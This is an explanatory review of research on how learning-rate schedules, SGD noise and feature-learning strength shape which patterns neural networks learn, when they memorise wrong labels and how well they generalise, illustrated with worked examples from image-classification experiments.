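Many practitioners start training with a high learning rate and lower it later, which is called annealing. Li, Wei and Ma (2020), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with an initial rate of either 0.1 or 0.01, and cut the rate by a factor of five at epochs 60, 120 and 150. The low-rate run was ahead until the first cut, but it finished with 84.9% accuracy on held-out images, against 90.4% for the high-rate run.

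Li and colleagues attribute such gaps to the two runs learning patterns in different orders. Once a network fits an example using one pattern, it learns little about other patterns from that example.

### Two patterns in one dataset

The proof that this can happen uses a dataset in which each input has two parts. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and either part can reveal it.

The first part is a random vector of dimension $d$ that carries a linear pattern. The label depends on which side of a hidden flat boundary the vector lies on. A linear classifier can fit this pattern, but it needs many examples to generalise because it has to estimate $d$ weights from inputs that are mostly noise.

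The second part carries a cluster pattern, which is a multiple of one of three vectors, $z-\zeta$, $z$ or $z+\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is much shorter than $z$. The middle vector corresponds to the label $+1$ and the outer two to $-1$. No linear classifier can separate the two classes, because the positive vector lies between the two negative ones. But the pattern has only three directions, so a network that can represent it needs few examples to learn it.

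In the informal version of the result, 20% of the examples contain only the linear pattern, 20% contain only the cluster pattern, and 60% contain both. A low-rate network quickly fits the cluster pattern wherever it appears, including in the 60% that contain both. With the logistic loss, the gradient from an example is proportional to $1/(1+e^{m})$, where $m$ is the output multiplied by the label. This factor falls from 0.5 at $m=0$ to 0.007 at $m=5$. The examples with both patterns therefore almost stop contributing before the network has learned much about their linear part, and the network has to learn the linear pattern from the 20% that contain only that pattern.

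At a high learning rate, the network cannot fit the cluster pattern at first. It learns the linear pattern from all the examples that contain it, 80% of the data. The training loss then levels off near $0.2\times\log 2\approx0.14$, because the network still predicts at chance on the 20% of examples with only the cluster pattern. Annealing the learning rate lets it fit those examples too, and 20% of the data is plenty for such a simple pattern.

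### Why a high rate blocks the cluster pattern

Let $g$ be the part of the network's output that depends on the second half of the input. To fit the cluster pattern, the network has to make

$$g(z+\zeta)+g(z-\zeta)-2g(z)$$

clearly negative. For any linear function this quantity is zero. In a ReLU network, a unit contributes to it only if the unit switches on or off somewhere between $z-\zeta$ and $z+\zeta$. Because $\zeta$ is so short, only a small fraction of the units do so at any time.

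The algorithm in the proof adds random Gaussian noise to every gradient. At a high learning rate, this noise shifts the weights enough that the set of units that switch between the three vectors keeps changing, and the updates that would fit the cluster pattern do not accumulate. Li and colleagues proved that the expression above stays close to zero until annealing. The linear pattern does not depend on exactly which units are on, so the network can learn it despite the noise. After annealing, the units' on-off states mostly stop changing, and the network can fit the cluster pattern without losing the linear one.

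The formal theorem uses less balanced proportions than 20/20/60. If the dataset has $N = d/\kappa^2$ examples for some small $\kappa$, the share with only the linear pattern is $p=\kappa^2/2$, or $d/2$ examples, which is too few to estimate $d$ weights. The low-rate network's test error is at least of order $p$, while the annealed network's is about $\kappa p$, up to a logarithmic factor. With 100 examples per dimension, $\kappa=0.1$ and $p=0.5\%$, so the proven gap affects only a small share of the test data.

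This result does not fit the simple explanation that a high rate helps by producing more feature learning. In the proof, the low-rate network's units mostly keep their initial on-off states, much as in the kernel regime, yet the network still learns the nonlinear pattern. The high-rate network's kernel changes rapidly, but because of random noise rather than features adapting to the labels.

### The patch experiment

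Li and colleagues then tested the idea on photographs. They added a $7\times7$-pixel patch to the centre of many CIFAR-10 training images, and small differences between the patches indicated the class. Of the images the network saw in training, 20% were ordinary photographs, 16% contained only a patch and 64% were photographs with a patch. One run started at a learning rate of 0.1 and dropped to 0.004 at epoch 30. Another used 0.004 throughout. A third also used 0.004, but added random noise to the hidden units' inputs and removed almost all of it after epoch 30.

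| Training | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy on a mix that includes patches |
|---|---|---|
| High rate, then annealed | 87.6% | 95.4% |
| Low rate | 69.9% | 92.8% |
| Low rate with added noise | 81.4% | 94.4% |

The low-rate network picked up the patch almost immediately, whereas the other two learned it only after the rate or noise dropped.

A high rate gives better accuracy on CIFAR-10 even without patches, so Li and colleagues also trained networks on unmodified photographs. With all 50,000 images, the low-rate network reached about 83% and the high-rate network 90%. With only the 10,000 patch-free images, they reached 65% and 76%, drops of about 18 and 14 points. By comparison, the patches lowered accuracy by about 13 points for the low-rate network and 2.4 points for the high-rate network. This suggests that the low-rate network learned little about the photographs that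 had patches.

The added noise recovered much of the accuracy lost at the low learning rate, which supports the idea that noise matters more than step size itself. On unmodified CIFAR-10, similar noise raised the low-rate network's accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%, though this comes from a single run.

### The patch is not a wrong label

Every label in the construction and the patch experiment is correct, so this work does not show that a high learning rate prevents a network from memorising wrong labels. The cluster pattern and the patch also predict the label on new data. The low-rate network does well on test images that contain a patch but fails on those without one, because it has relied too heavily on the patch.

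Li and colleagues add to the confusion by writing that the network "memorises" the patch and calling the linear pattern noisy. In the terms used above, both patterns are signal, and the high-rate network first learns the one buried in more input noise. A wrong label is different, because the network can fit it only through details of that one input. Memorising those details may also require finely tuned weights that gradient noise would disrupt, but the theorem does not cover that case.

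### Annealing in a model with no features

The proof by Li and colleagues depends on a nonlinear network. But Nakkiran (2020) showed in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems* that annealing can also improve generalisation in linear regression with two weights, where there are no features to learn and the loss has a single minimum.

Each input is one of two unit vectors, with equal probability, so each example gives information about only one of the two weights. In a training set of three examples, there is a 75% chance that one of the vectors appears twice and the other once. If $a$ and $b$ are the errors in the corresponding weights, the losses are

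$$\text{training loss} = \tfrac23a^2+\tfrac13b^2, \qquad \text{test loss} = \tfrac12a^2+\tfrac12b^2$$

The training loss overweights $a$ and underweights $b$. Suppose the errors $a$ and $b$ both start at 1 and training stops when the training loss reaches 0.001. Under gradient flow, $a$ shrinks as $e^{-4\tau/3}$ and $b$ only as $e^{-2\tau/3}$, where $\tau$ is the effective training time. When training stops, nearly all the remaining error is in $b$, with $b^2\approx0.003$, and the test loss is about 0.0015.

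A learning rate of 1.5 is the critical rate for the direction of $a$. Each step multiplies $a$ by $-1$ and $b$ by 0, so the first step removes the error in $b$ but doesn't shrink $a$. If the rate then drops, gradient flow shrinks $a$ until the training loss, $\frac23a^2$, reaches 0.001. The test loss is then 0.00075, half that of the run without annealing at the same training loss.

The advantage exists only because training stops before the loss reaches zero. With unlimited training, both runs would find the correct weights. Nakkiran presents the example as a complement to the work of Li and colleagues, and notes that real networks have many separate minima, so a high initial rate may also affect which minimum training reaches. The example still shows that a benefit from annealing is not by itself evidence of feature learning.

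### Feature learning and easy examples

The feature-learning strength $\gamma$ also affects what a network learns first. In *Lazy vs hasty*, George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) compared ordinary training at $\gamma=1$ with nearly linear training (the kernel regime) at $\gamma=0.01$, starting from the same initial weights. They scaled the learning rate as $\gamma^2$ to keep the initial speed of learning the same, so the experiment does not test learning rate. Training was still slower at $\gamma=0.01$, so they compared the runs at equal training loss instead of equal time.

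Researchers ranked CIFAR-10 images by how reliably other networks classified each one correctly without having trained on it. Networks in both the kernel and feature-learning regimes fitted the regular images, which were reliably classified, before the unusual ones, but the difference was larger with feature learning.

They then gave 15% of the images a wrong label. At first, both networks learned only from the correctly labelled images, and their loss on the wrong labels went up. The kernel-regime network started to memorise wrong labels when its average loss on the correctly labelled images had fallen to 1.5, and the feature-learning network started when its loss had fallen to 1.25. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. The feature-learning network therefore learned more of the signal before it began to memorise, and it reached a lower minimum test loss.

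They also solved a small model that shows how the order can change. In the kernel regime, how fast the model learns a direction depends only on the inputs. With feature learning and small initial weights, it depends on how strongly the inputs in that direction correlate with the labels. For example, two training inputs could be perpendicular, one with length 2 and a target of 0.5, and the other with length 1 and a target of 4. In the kernel regime, speed is proportional to squared length, so the model learns the long input four times as fast as the short one. With feature learning, speed is proportional to length times target, which is 1 for the long input and 4 for the short one, so the model learns the short one faster.

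Favouring easy patterns can also do harm. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in the test data. In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water, but some appear on land. George and colleagues found that feature-learning networks picked up the background faster than a nearly linear network did. Early in training, the nearly linear network was more accurate on a balanced test set. It later lost this lead, and the feature-learning networks finished slightly more accurate.

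### Oscillation and sparse features

Work from 2022 and 2023 proposed two other ways a high learning rate could affect what a network learns. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) starts from a plateau in the training loss. With a high rate, the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 soon stopped falling, but the longer the network stayed on this plateau before annealing, the better it generalised. Test error ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the learning rate and schedule.

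Andriushchenko and colleagues' explanation relies on SGD noise growing with the training loss. They show that an SGD step on one random example is equivalent to a step on the full dataset with randomly perturbed labels, and that the size of the perturbation depends on the current loss. Unlike label noise in the dataset, these perturbations change at every step. The noise therefore stays strong while the loss plateaus. In a diagonal linear network, such noise shrinks the weights that the signal does not need. They conjecture that in deep networks it leads to sparse features, so that only a few units respond to any given input. Their experiments agree with this, but the proof covers only simple models.

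*Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) examines how oscillation during training affects what a network learns. In its dataset, every input contains a weak signal, such as the shape of an object, and most inputs also contain a strong signal, such as a typical background. A network trained with a low learning rate learns the strong signal but hardly learns the weak one, so it fails on test inputs that lack the strong signal. With a high learning rate, the network's output keeps oscillating around the correct value, which gradually causes the network to learn the weak signal.

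The swings do not cancel out because each update multiplies a weight by a factor that depends on the current error. Suppose the correct output is 1 and there is a single training example. Let $s$ be the weight on the strong signal and $w$ the weight on the weak one. While $w$ is small, the output $f$ is essentially $s^2$, and the updates are

$$s' = s\,[1+c(1-f)], \qquad w' = w\,[1+c\rho(1-f)]$$

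where $c$ is proportional to the learning rate and $\rho$ is the squared ratio of the weak signal's size to the strong one's. At $c\approx1.106$, the output can alternate between 1.25 and about 0.65. The strong weight shrinks by a factor of 0.724 and then grows by 1.382, which brings it back to where it started. But the output is below the target by 0.35 and above it by only 0.25, so on average the error pushes the weak weight up. If the weak signal is a fifth as large as the strong one, $\rho=0.04$, and the weak weight grows by about 0.4% per pair of steps. After 1,000 pairs it is about 57 times as large. A low rate would have removed the error, and with it the push on $w$, long before then.

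Lu and colleagues proved a version of this for many training examples, but they assumed that the output on inputs with the strong signal keeps missing its target by at least a fixed amount, rather than deriving this oscillation from the learning rate. Their simulation used only 16 training examples, two of which lacked the strong signal. Neither the theory nor the simulation includes wrong labels.

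### Learning rate and spurious correlations

More recent experiments support the idea that a high learning rate makes networks rely less on backgrounds and similar shortcuts. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained fully connected networks, convolutional networks, ResNets and a vision transformer on datasets with spurious correlations. In one dataset, each image showed two handwritten digits, and the brighter one matched the label in 97.5% of training images but did not help predict it at test time. Across datasets, higher rates gave better accuracy when the shortcut no longer worked, up to the point where training became unstable. Annealing can't explain this result in most of the experiments, because the rate stayed constant until training accuracy reached 100%.

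In the mechanism Barsbey and colleagues propose, networks learn the shortcut first at any learning rate, but a high rate makes their outputs grow quickly. The network then makes confident wrong predictions on the few training examples that contradict the shortcut, which cross-entropy penalises heavily.

Suppose there are two classes, 2.5% of examples contradict the shortcut, and the network's output has size 2 in the direction the shortcut indicates. The loss is 0.127 on an example that fits the shortcut and 2.127 on one that contradicts it, so the contradicting examples account for about 30% of the total loss. If the output grows to 6, the two losses are 0.0025 and 6.0025, and the contradicting examples' share rises to 98%. Almost the entire gradient now pushes the network away from the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues found that the highest share these examples reached during training strongly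 correlated with accuracy on test data without the shortcut.

George and colleagues, by contrast, found that feature-learning networks were initially more prone to spurious correlations. Raising the learning rate and raising $\gamma$ therefore have different effects on what a network learns.

The main experiments by Barsbey and colleagues do not test wrong labels, and their mechanism gives a reason to expect the opposite effect when labels are wrong. A mislabelled cat image also produces the high loss of a confident mistake, so it would take up a growing share of the gradient. The network can respond to an example that contradicts a shortcut by learning a better feature, but no better feature exists for a mislabelled example, so the network can reduce the loss only by becoming less confident or by memorising the example.

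### Which examples gain at the edge of stability

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, observed an effect in this direction. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers to tell automobiles from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using the full dataset at every step. When the sharpness first reached $2/\eta$, they split the run in two. One copy kept the learning rate of 0.01 and stayed at the edge of stability. The other continued at 0.005, which raised the threshold from 200 to 400 and let the sharpness grow further. The copies were identical until the split, so any later difference came from the change in learning rate.

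They tracked four groups of 50 training images and compared their losses at equal effective training time, until the low-rate copy reached its own edge of stability.

| Group | Construction | Effect of the higher rate, squared error | Effect of the higher rate, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | close to the average image of its class | slower fitting | no gain |
| Boundary | similar to images of both classes | slower fitting | no gain |
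| Atypical | pushed far away from the other class | faster fitting | no gain |
| Mislabelled | typical image with the wrong label | faster fitting | faster fitting |

Kwag and colleagues explain this through self-stabilisation, which pushes the weights towards lower sharpness $\lambda$. If the average push is $-c\nabla\lambda$, it changes the loss $\ell_k$ of group $k$ at the rate $-c\,\nabla\ell_k\cdot\nabla\lambda$. A group benefits if the weight changes that lower the sharpness also lower its loss. Kwag and colleagues found that the groups that benefited had large gradients along the direction of highest curvature.

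Both the direction and the size of the gradient mattered. Kwag and colleagues had moved all the atypical images along the same line, so their gradients reinforced each other. Moving the images the same distance in random directions removed most of the effect. Under cross-entropy, the atypical images' gradients were still in the right direction but became tiny once the network had fitted those images with confidence. The mislabelled images kept large gradients, so they were the only group to gain.

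These experiments contradict any general rule that a higher rate delays the fitting of wrong labels. However, only 50 of the 10,000 images had deliberately wrong labels, and the comparison covers a limited stretch of training. If the rate dropped well after the sharpness had levelled off, both copies ended up with similar results. The group that gained also varied. For cats and dogs, the boundary images gained, because they were then the farthest from their class average. In a small ResNet, mainly the mislabelled images gained. On low-resolution ImageNet images, the trade-off remained with two or three classes, but with five or ten, every group did better at the lower rate.

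Full-batch training also removes SGD noise, which is central to Li and colleagues' explanation. Kwag and colleagues found a similar trade-off with batches of 128, but there the atypical inputs gained most.

### Direct tests with wrong labels

The direct evidence on learning rate and wrong labels is limited mainly to a few experiments on small datasets, and the older ones suggest the opposite of what Kwag and colleagues found. *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2018) trained networks for 120 epochs on CIFAR images with wrong labels, at a constant learning rate of either 0.2 or 0.02. Test accuracy stayed high at 0.2, but at 0.02 it rose early and then gradually fell as the network fitted the wrong labels.

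*Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) reports a similar contrast in the training loss. At a constant learning rate of 0.1, the network fitted correctly labelled examples better than mislabelled ones, while at 0.001 it fitted the wrong labels faster. *How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (2019) compared a low constant rate with a high rate that later dropped. The two gave roughly the same accuracy on clean data, but with 10% noisy data added, the high initial rate reduced memorisation of the noise and improved accuracy on the more complex patterns.

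Effective training time cannot explain these results. Over 120 epochs, the run with a learning rate of 0.2 covers ten times as much effective time as the run at 0.02, yet it memorises less. SGD noise is a more likely cause, but these comparisons change the SGD temperature and the step size together, so they cannot show which matters.

A high rate seems to postpone memorisation more than prevent it. In a longer run, *Joint Optimization Framework* started at 0.2 and divided the rate by ten after 200 epochs and again after 400. The network eventually fitted the wrong labels, even with a noise rate of 90%. *Unleashing the Potential of Regularization Strategies* nevertheless recommends a sharp drop to 1% of the initial rate once the loss has levelled off, and reports that this schedule is robust to label noise. The difference could be due to how long training continues after the drop, because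 memorisation takes time.

A network can memorise wrong labels even if its learning rate never drops. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) trained fully connected networks with the Adam optimiser at a constant rate, with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, after test accuracy had peaked, and by epoch 200 the networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels. All runs used the same learning rate, so they do not show whether a higher one would have delayed memorisation.

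Networks sometimes learn wrong labels before correct ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained networks on arithmetic tasks with some wrong answers, using the full dataset at every step. Accuracy rose first on the wrong labels, then on the correct ones, and the order was similar on MNIST digits. The proposed explanation is that, without random batches, a mislabelled example can contribute a larger gradient than a correctly labelled one. Kwag and colleagues' main experiments also used the full dataset, whereas the comparisons in which a high learning rate held back memorisation used random batches. This difference is consistent with SGD noise protecting against memorisation, but testing that would require varying batch size and learning rate separately on the same mislabelled data.

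## Does stronger feature learning always generalise better?

Stronger feature learning helps when the labels depend on a few directions in the input and the training set is large enough to reveal them. On other tasks it raises the test error, even if every training label is correct. In 2026 experiments on standard image classifiers, an intermediate feature-learning strength $\gamma$ worked best.

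### Labels that depend on one direction

*Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues, 2021) analyses the stripe model, a task that suits feature learning. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors of dimension $d$, but the label depends only on the first coordinate, $x_1$, so the other $d-1$ coordinates are input noise. The label is $-1$ if $x_1$ lies between $-0.3$ and about 1.19, and $+1$ otherwise, which makes the two labels equally common.

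They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units on the hinge loss, using $\gamma=10^6$ for the feature-learning runs. With $\gamma$ this large, the outputs stay below the margin for a long time, so every example keeps contributing to the gradient.

During this early phase, the weights of each hidden unit grow exponentially. The gradient along $x_1$ has a consistent direction because $x_1$ determines the label. Along the other, irrelevant coordinates, the contributions of different examples mostly cancel. With $p$ examples, they leave a random remainder of relative size $1/\sqrt p$, so the weights on these coordinates end up about $\sqrt p$ times smaller than the weight on $x_1$. For 10,000 examples, this factor is about 100, apart from constants.

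This has nearly the same effect as dividing the irrelevant coordinates of every input by $\sqrt p$. Two inputs that differ only in those coordinates become very similar for the trained network. In the kernel regime, the kernel keeps its initial equal weighting of all directions.

In both regimes, the test error falls as a power of the number of examples, $p^{-\beta}$. Earlier work on kernel classifiers gives $\beta=d/(3d-2)$ for the kernel regime. It also predicts that compressing the irrelevant coordinates by a factor $\Lambda$ multiplies the error by $\Lambda^{-2(d-1)/(3d-2)}$. Setting $\Lambda=\sqrt p$ adds $(d-1)/(3d-2)$ to the exponent:

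$$\beta_{\text{kernel}} = \frac{d}{3d-2}, \qquad \beta_{\text{feature}} = \frac{2d-1}{3d-2}$$

For $d=10$, the exponents are 0.36 in the kernel regime and 0.68 with feature learning. Ten times as much data therefore multiplies the error by about 0.44 in the kernel regime and by about 0.21 with feature learning. Halving the error takes about seven times as much data in the kernel regime, but less than three times as much with feature learning.

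The second exponent depends on the assumption that compression accounts for the whole benefit of feature learning. To test this, Paccolat and colleagues compressed the inputs by the factor they had measured in trained networks, then used the initial kernel on the compressed inputs. The test error closely matched that of the feature-learning network. Simulations with $d=5$ and $d=10$ agreed with both exponents.

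The advantage is smaller when more directions matter. If the label depends on whether a three-dimensional input lies inside a cylinder, two directions are relevant and only one is irrelevant. The predicted exponents are 0.43 for the kernel regime and 0.5 for feature learning. For a convolutional network on MNIST digits, Geiger and colleagues give exponents of 1/3 and 1/2 respectively.

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) describes a similar case. Networks had to decide whether two symbols were the same or different, including symbols absent from training. Those with stronger feature learning needed substantially fewer training symbols, and the theory predicts nearly perfect test accuracy with as few as five.

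### Image tasks where the kernel regime did better

Results on photographs and handwritten characters were less favourable to feature learning. Geiger and colleagues compared the two regimes on 10,000 training images per dataset, after randomly merging the classes into two groups. The networks fitted all the training examples.

| Network | Data | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST digits | kernel |
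| Fully connected | EMNIST letters | kernel |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | kernel |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | kernel |
| Fully connected | MNIST, reduced to ten numbers per image | feature learning, slightly |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | feature learning |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | unclear |

The optimiser does not explain the difference between architectures. The convolutional networks were trained with Adam and most of the fully connected ones with gradient flow, but a fully connected network trained with Adam on CIFAR-10 still did better in the kernel regime. The result also depended on the data. On MNIST, feature learning did slightly better once Geiger and colleagues had reduced each image to its position along the ten directions in which the images vary most. On Fashion-MNIST, the convolutional network did best in a narrow range of intermediate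 $\gamma$, a pattern that later work also found in larger networks.

### Sparse features and smooth targets

Feature learning can make fully connected networks generalise worse on images, although the stripe model suggests it should help, since the pixels near the edges often carry little information about the class. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*. When the initial weights are small, training gathers the hidden units around a limited number of directions, so even a very wide network behaves like one with at most about as many distinct units as training examples. This is efficient if only a few directions matter, but it makes smooth functions hard to represent.

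The simplest example is a target that equals 1 everywhere on a circle. A ReLU unit without a bias term outputs the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. The outputs of many units spread evenly around the circle add up to a nearly constant value. With only four units, pointing north, south, east and west, the sum is $|\cos\theta|+|\sin\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the input's position on the circle, and it varies between 1 and 1.41. With eight evenly spaced units, the sum still varies by about 8%.

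Petrini and colleagues extended the argument to random target functions on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. If the target is smooth enough, the test error with $n$ examples scales as $n^{-\beta}$, with

$$\beta_{\text{kernel}} = \frac{2d}{d-1}, \qquad \beta_{\text{feature}} = \frac{d+2}{d-1}$$

For $d=5$, these exponents are 2.5 and 1.75, so ten times more data cuts the error about 316-fold in the kernel regime but only about 56-fold with feature learning. If the target is rough enough, the two exponents are equal and the kernel regime has no advantage. The derivation is a scaling argument, not a full proof, but simulations supported it.

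To connect this with image classification, they considered small smooth deformations, such as a slight stretch, which do not change what an image shows and so should hardly change a good classifier's output. They moved each pixel by about one pixel on average and compared the resulting change in output with the change caused by random noise of the same size. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the output was less sensitive to deformations in the kernel regime than in the feature-learning regime, and the test error was also lower.

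This is a correlation, so it does not prove that deformations cause the extra errors. It also does not explain why convolutional networks succeed, since feature learning makes them less sensitive to deformations during training. Petrini and colleagues considered explaining their success an open problem.

### More change does not mean better features

These results seem less contradictory if how much features change is separate from how useful the change is. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, tested this by training on shuffled labels, which contain nothing that could generalise. In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the change in the kernel did not distinguish training on true labels from training on shuffled ones, so a large change can help a network memorise its training labels.

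They also used an artificial task on which ordinary networks beat their initial kernels by orders of magnitude once they have about a thousand examples. The kernel at first changed more with true labels than with shuffled ones. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference but left the test error largely unchanged. *Two Speeds of Learning* similarly reports nearly identical test accuracy at five feature-learning strengths on a task with clouds of Gaussian points, although the features differed.

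In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) worked out for a simple case exactly when learned features help. A very wide deep linear network takes one gradient step, and ridge regression then makes predictions from the features of one layer. Compared with using the initial features, the gradient step only multiplies the predictions by a constant of at least 1.

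The ridge penalty shrinks predictions towards zero, and the constant partly reverses this. For a small penalty, the constant lowers the bias, which is the error of the average prediction over many training sets. It also raises the variance, which is how much predictions vary between training sets, because it amplifies the noise in the labels.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the data. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved that the learned features cannot generalise better than the initial features fitted with a well-chosen penalty if the inputs vary equally in all directions, or if they vary more in one direction but the target does not depend on it. If the target does depend on that direction, feature learning can generalise better when the signal-to-noise ratio is high enough. Bhandarkar and Hanin proved an advantage at ratios above about 0.06 when there are a fifth as many examples as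 input dimensions and the inputs vary far more in that direction than in the others.

This result has a narrow scope. Multiplying all outputs by the same positive constant affects the error in regression but not the decisions of a two-class classifier, because the outputs keep their signs. In the stripe model, feature learning helps a great deal even though the inputs vary equally in all directions, because the network is nonlinear and trains for many steps.

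Features that suit one task can also be a disadvantage when the task changes. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) trained networks on tasks that changed over time and found that stronger feature learning made them forget more of the earlier tasks. Where feature learning was strongest, too high a learning rate may have caused some of the extra forgetting.

### An intermediate strength on CIFAR

Comparing only the two extremes can miss a better setting in between. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, therefore swept the output scale and learning rate together. They trained VGG19 and ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

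They multiplied each network's output by a constant $c$ and divided the learning rate by the same constant. A smaller $c$ means stronger feature learning, so $c=1/16$ corresponds to a $\gamma$ 16 times the default. The joint sweep matters because the best learning rate depends on $c$, and because Sclocchi and colleagues had found that raising $\gamma$ and raising the SGD temperature can have opposite effects on test error.

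Each run used SGD with batches of 128 images for 80 epochs, without momentum, weight decay, learning-rate annealing or data augmentation. Yeom and colleagues included a setting only if training accuracy exceeded 99% with all three random seeds. They recorded each run's highest test accuracy at any point in training, then averaged these values over the seeds.

In every network and on both datasets, an intermediate $c$ gave the best results. In one case on CIFAR-100, tuning only the learning rate and leaving $c$ at its default of 1 gave at most 53.57% accuracy. The highest accuracy at $c=1/16$ was 59.76%, and reducing $c$ further lowered it.

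Too little training is unlikely to explain the drop at very small $c$. Strong feature learning usually takes more steps, but these networks had fitted nearly all the training images, and Yeom and colleagues report that their test accuracy had already peaked. Late overfitting cannot explain the drop either, because Yeom and colleagues compared peak test accuracies. In a separate test with ResNet-18, stopping each run at its lowest validation loss did not change which $c$ was best.

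The choice of $c$ mattered more on harder tasks. Yeom and colleagues used BigGAN, an image generator, to produce pictures of ten dog breeds. They controlled the variety of the pictures by letting 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's random inputs vary. The more varied the pictures, the more accuracy ResNet-18 lost when $c$ was away from its best value.

These experiments did not include transformers or adaptive optimisers, and the lack of augmentation kept accuracy low. They show that an intermediate strength of feature learning can generalise best in ordinary classifiers, but they do not show that a 16-fold increase in $\gamma$ would improve a carefully tuned modern training run.

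### Over-alignment and over-fitting

To explain the intermediate optimum, Yeom and colleagues analysed a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss. Each input is $x=ys+\sigma z$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, $s$ is a unit vector in the signal direction, and $z$ is Gaussian noise. All the labels are correct. The initial weights have scale $\alpha$, and a smaller $\alpha$ means stronger feature learning.

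Training has two phases when $\alpha$ is small:

1. The weights turn while the outputs stay close to zero and the loss barely falls. Each active unit comes to respond to only one class, and its weights turn towards the average training input of that class. This phase lasts for a time proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$, so smaller initial weights have longer to align. In the analysis, the remaining angle shrinks as $\sqrt\alpha$.
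2. The weights grow and the loss falls, but their direction hardly changes. When training reaches the target loss, the classifier still points roughly where the first phase left it.

The difficulty is that the average of the training inputs is not the true signal. It also contains the average of their noise. With $n$ examples of a class in $d$ dimensions, the angle $\phi$ between this average and the signal satisfies approximately

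$$\tan\phi = \sigma\sqrt{d/n}$$

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and $d=400$. With 100 examples, $\tan\phi=1$ and the average points 45° away from the signal. A classifier along the true signal would misclassify 2.3% of new inputs, and one along the training average 7.9%. With 10,000 examples, the angle falls to about 6° and the two error rates are almost equal.

Yeom and colleagues call this problem over-alignment. They describe the directions a trained classifier may take as a cone around the training average. The cone narrows as $\alpha$ gets smaller. If it is too narrow to contain the true signal, even the best classifier inside it makes avoidable errors. A wider cone removes these errors but also contains many directions that fit noise in the training inputs. The over-fitting term is the gap in error between the trained classifier and the best one in the cone. The total excess error is the sum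 of the over-alignment and over-fitting terms, so the best $\alpha$ balances them.

The argument is an incomplete explanation. Widening the cone reduces over-alignment by definition, because it adds candidate directions, but this does not mean that training will find a better one. The theorem gives only an upper bound on over-fitting, and the claim that directions hardly change in the second phase relies partly on an approximation. Yeom and colleagues therefore checked the trade-off in simulations with 50 training examples in 128 dimensions, and found that the excess error was lowest at an intermediate $\alpha$.

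The proof also requires that training inputs of the same class all point in broadly similar directions, and that inputs of different classes point in broadly opposite ones. Photographs do not satisfy this condition, so the mechanism in the theory may explain the CIFAR results, but the proof does not establish that it does.

### Repeated data and fresh data

The CIFAR results appear to conflict with those of Atanasov and colleagues, who found that large $\gamma$ did not hurt performance when networks trained for long enough, with fresh examples at every step.

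Over-alignment could explain how both results are right. As the number of examples grows, the training average approaches the true signal, so aligning closely with it does less harm. Yeom and colleagues show that with abundant data the trade-off disappears and the best $\alpha$ goes to zero, which means ever stronger feature learning.

They also tested how the best output multiplier changes with training set size, using a five-layer convolutional network and generated images. The best multiplier fell as they added data, close to the predicted scaling of $1/n^2$ at fixed width. Under that scaling, doubling the number of images makes the best $\gamma$ four times larger. A $\gamma$ that would be harmful with a few thousand images could therefore be beneficial with millions.

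Fully connected networks on handwritten digits fit this pattern. They performed better in the kernel regime when Geiger and colleagues trained them repeatedly on 10,000 images, but large $\gamma$ did not hurt performance when Atanasov and colleagues used a million synthetic digits. The experiments also differ in their labels and training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Repeating data can also reverse the effect of other training choices. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (2023) compared batch sizes on C4, a large collection of web text. Small batches, which add SGD noise, led to a lower final loss when training repeated the data, but runs with less noise did better on fresh data.

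More data does not always remove the penalty, though. In Petrini and colleagues' theory of smooth targets, both errors approach zero as the dataset grows, but the error with feature learning shrinks more slowly than the kernel regime's. For $d=5$, the ratio of the feature-learning error to the kernel error grows as $n^{0.75}$. The theory assumes the network fits a fixed training set exactly, which a network that sees each example only once does not have to do.

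Limited data is therefore a plausible explanation for the conflicting results on image classifiers, but the evidence does not separate the effect of having few distinct examples from the effect of repeating them. Yeom and colleagues varied the size of their dataset but always trained on it repeatedly, while Atanasov and colleagues used each example only once.

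## Why do networks in the kernel regime ignore wrong labels at first?

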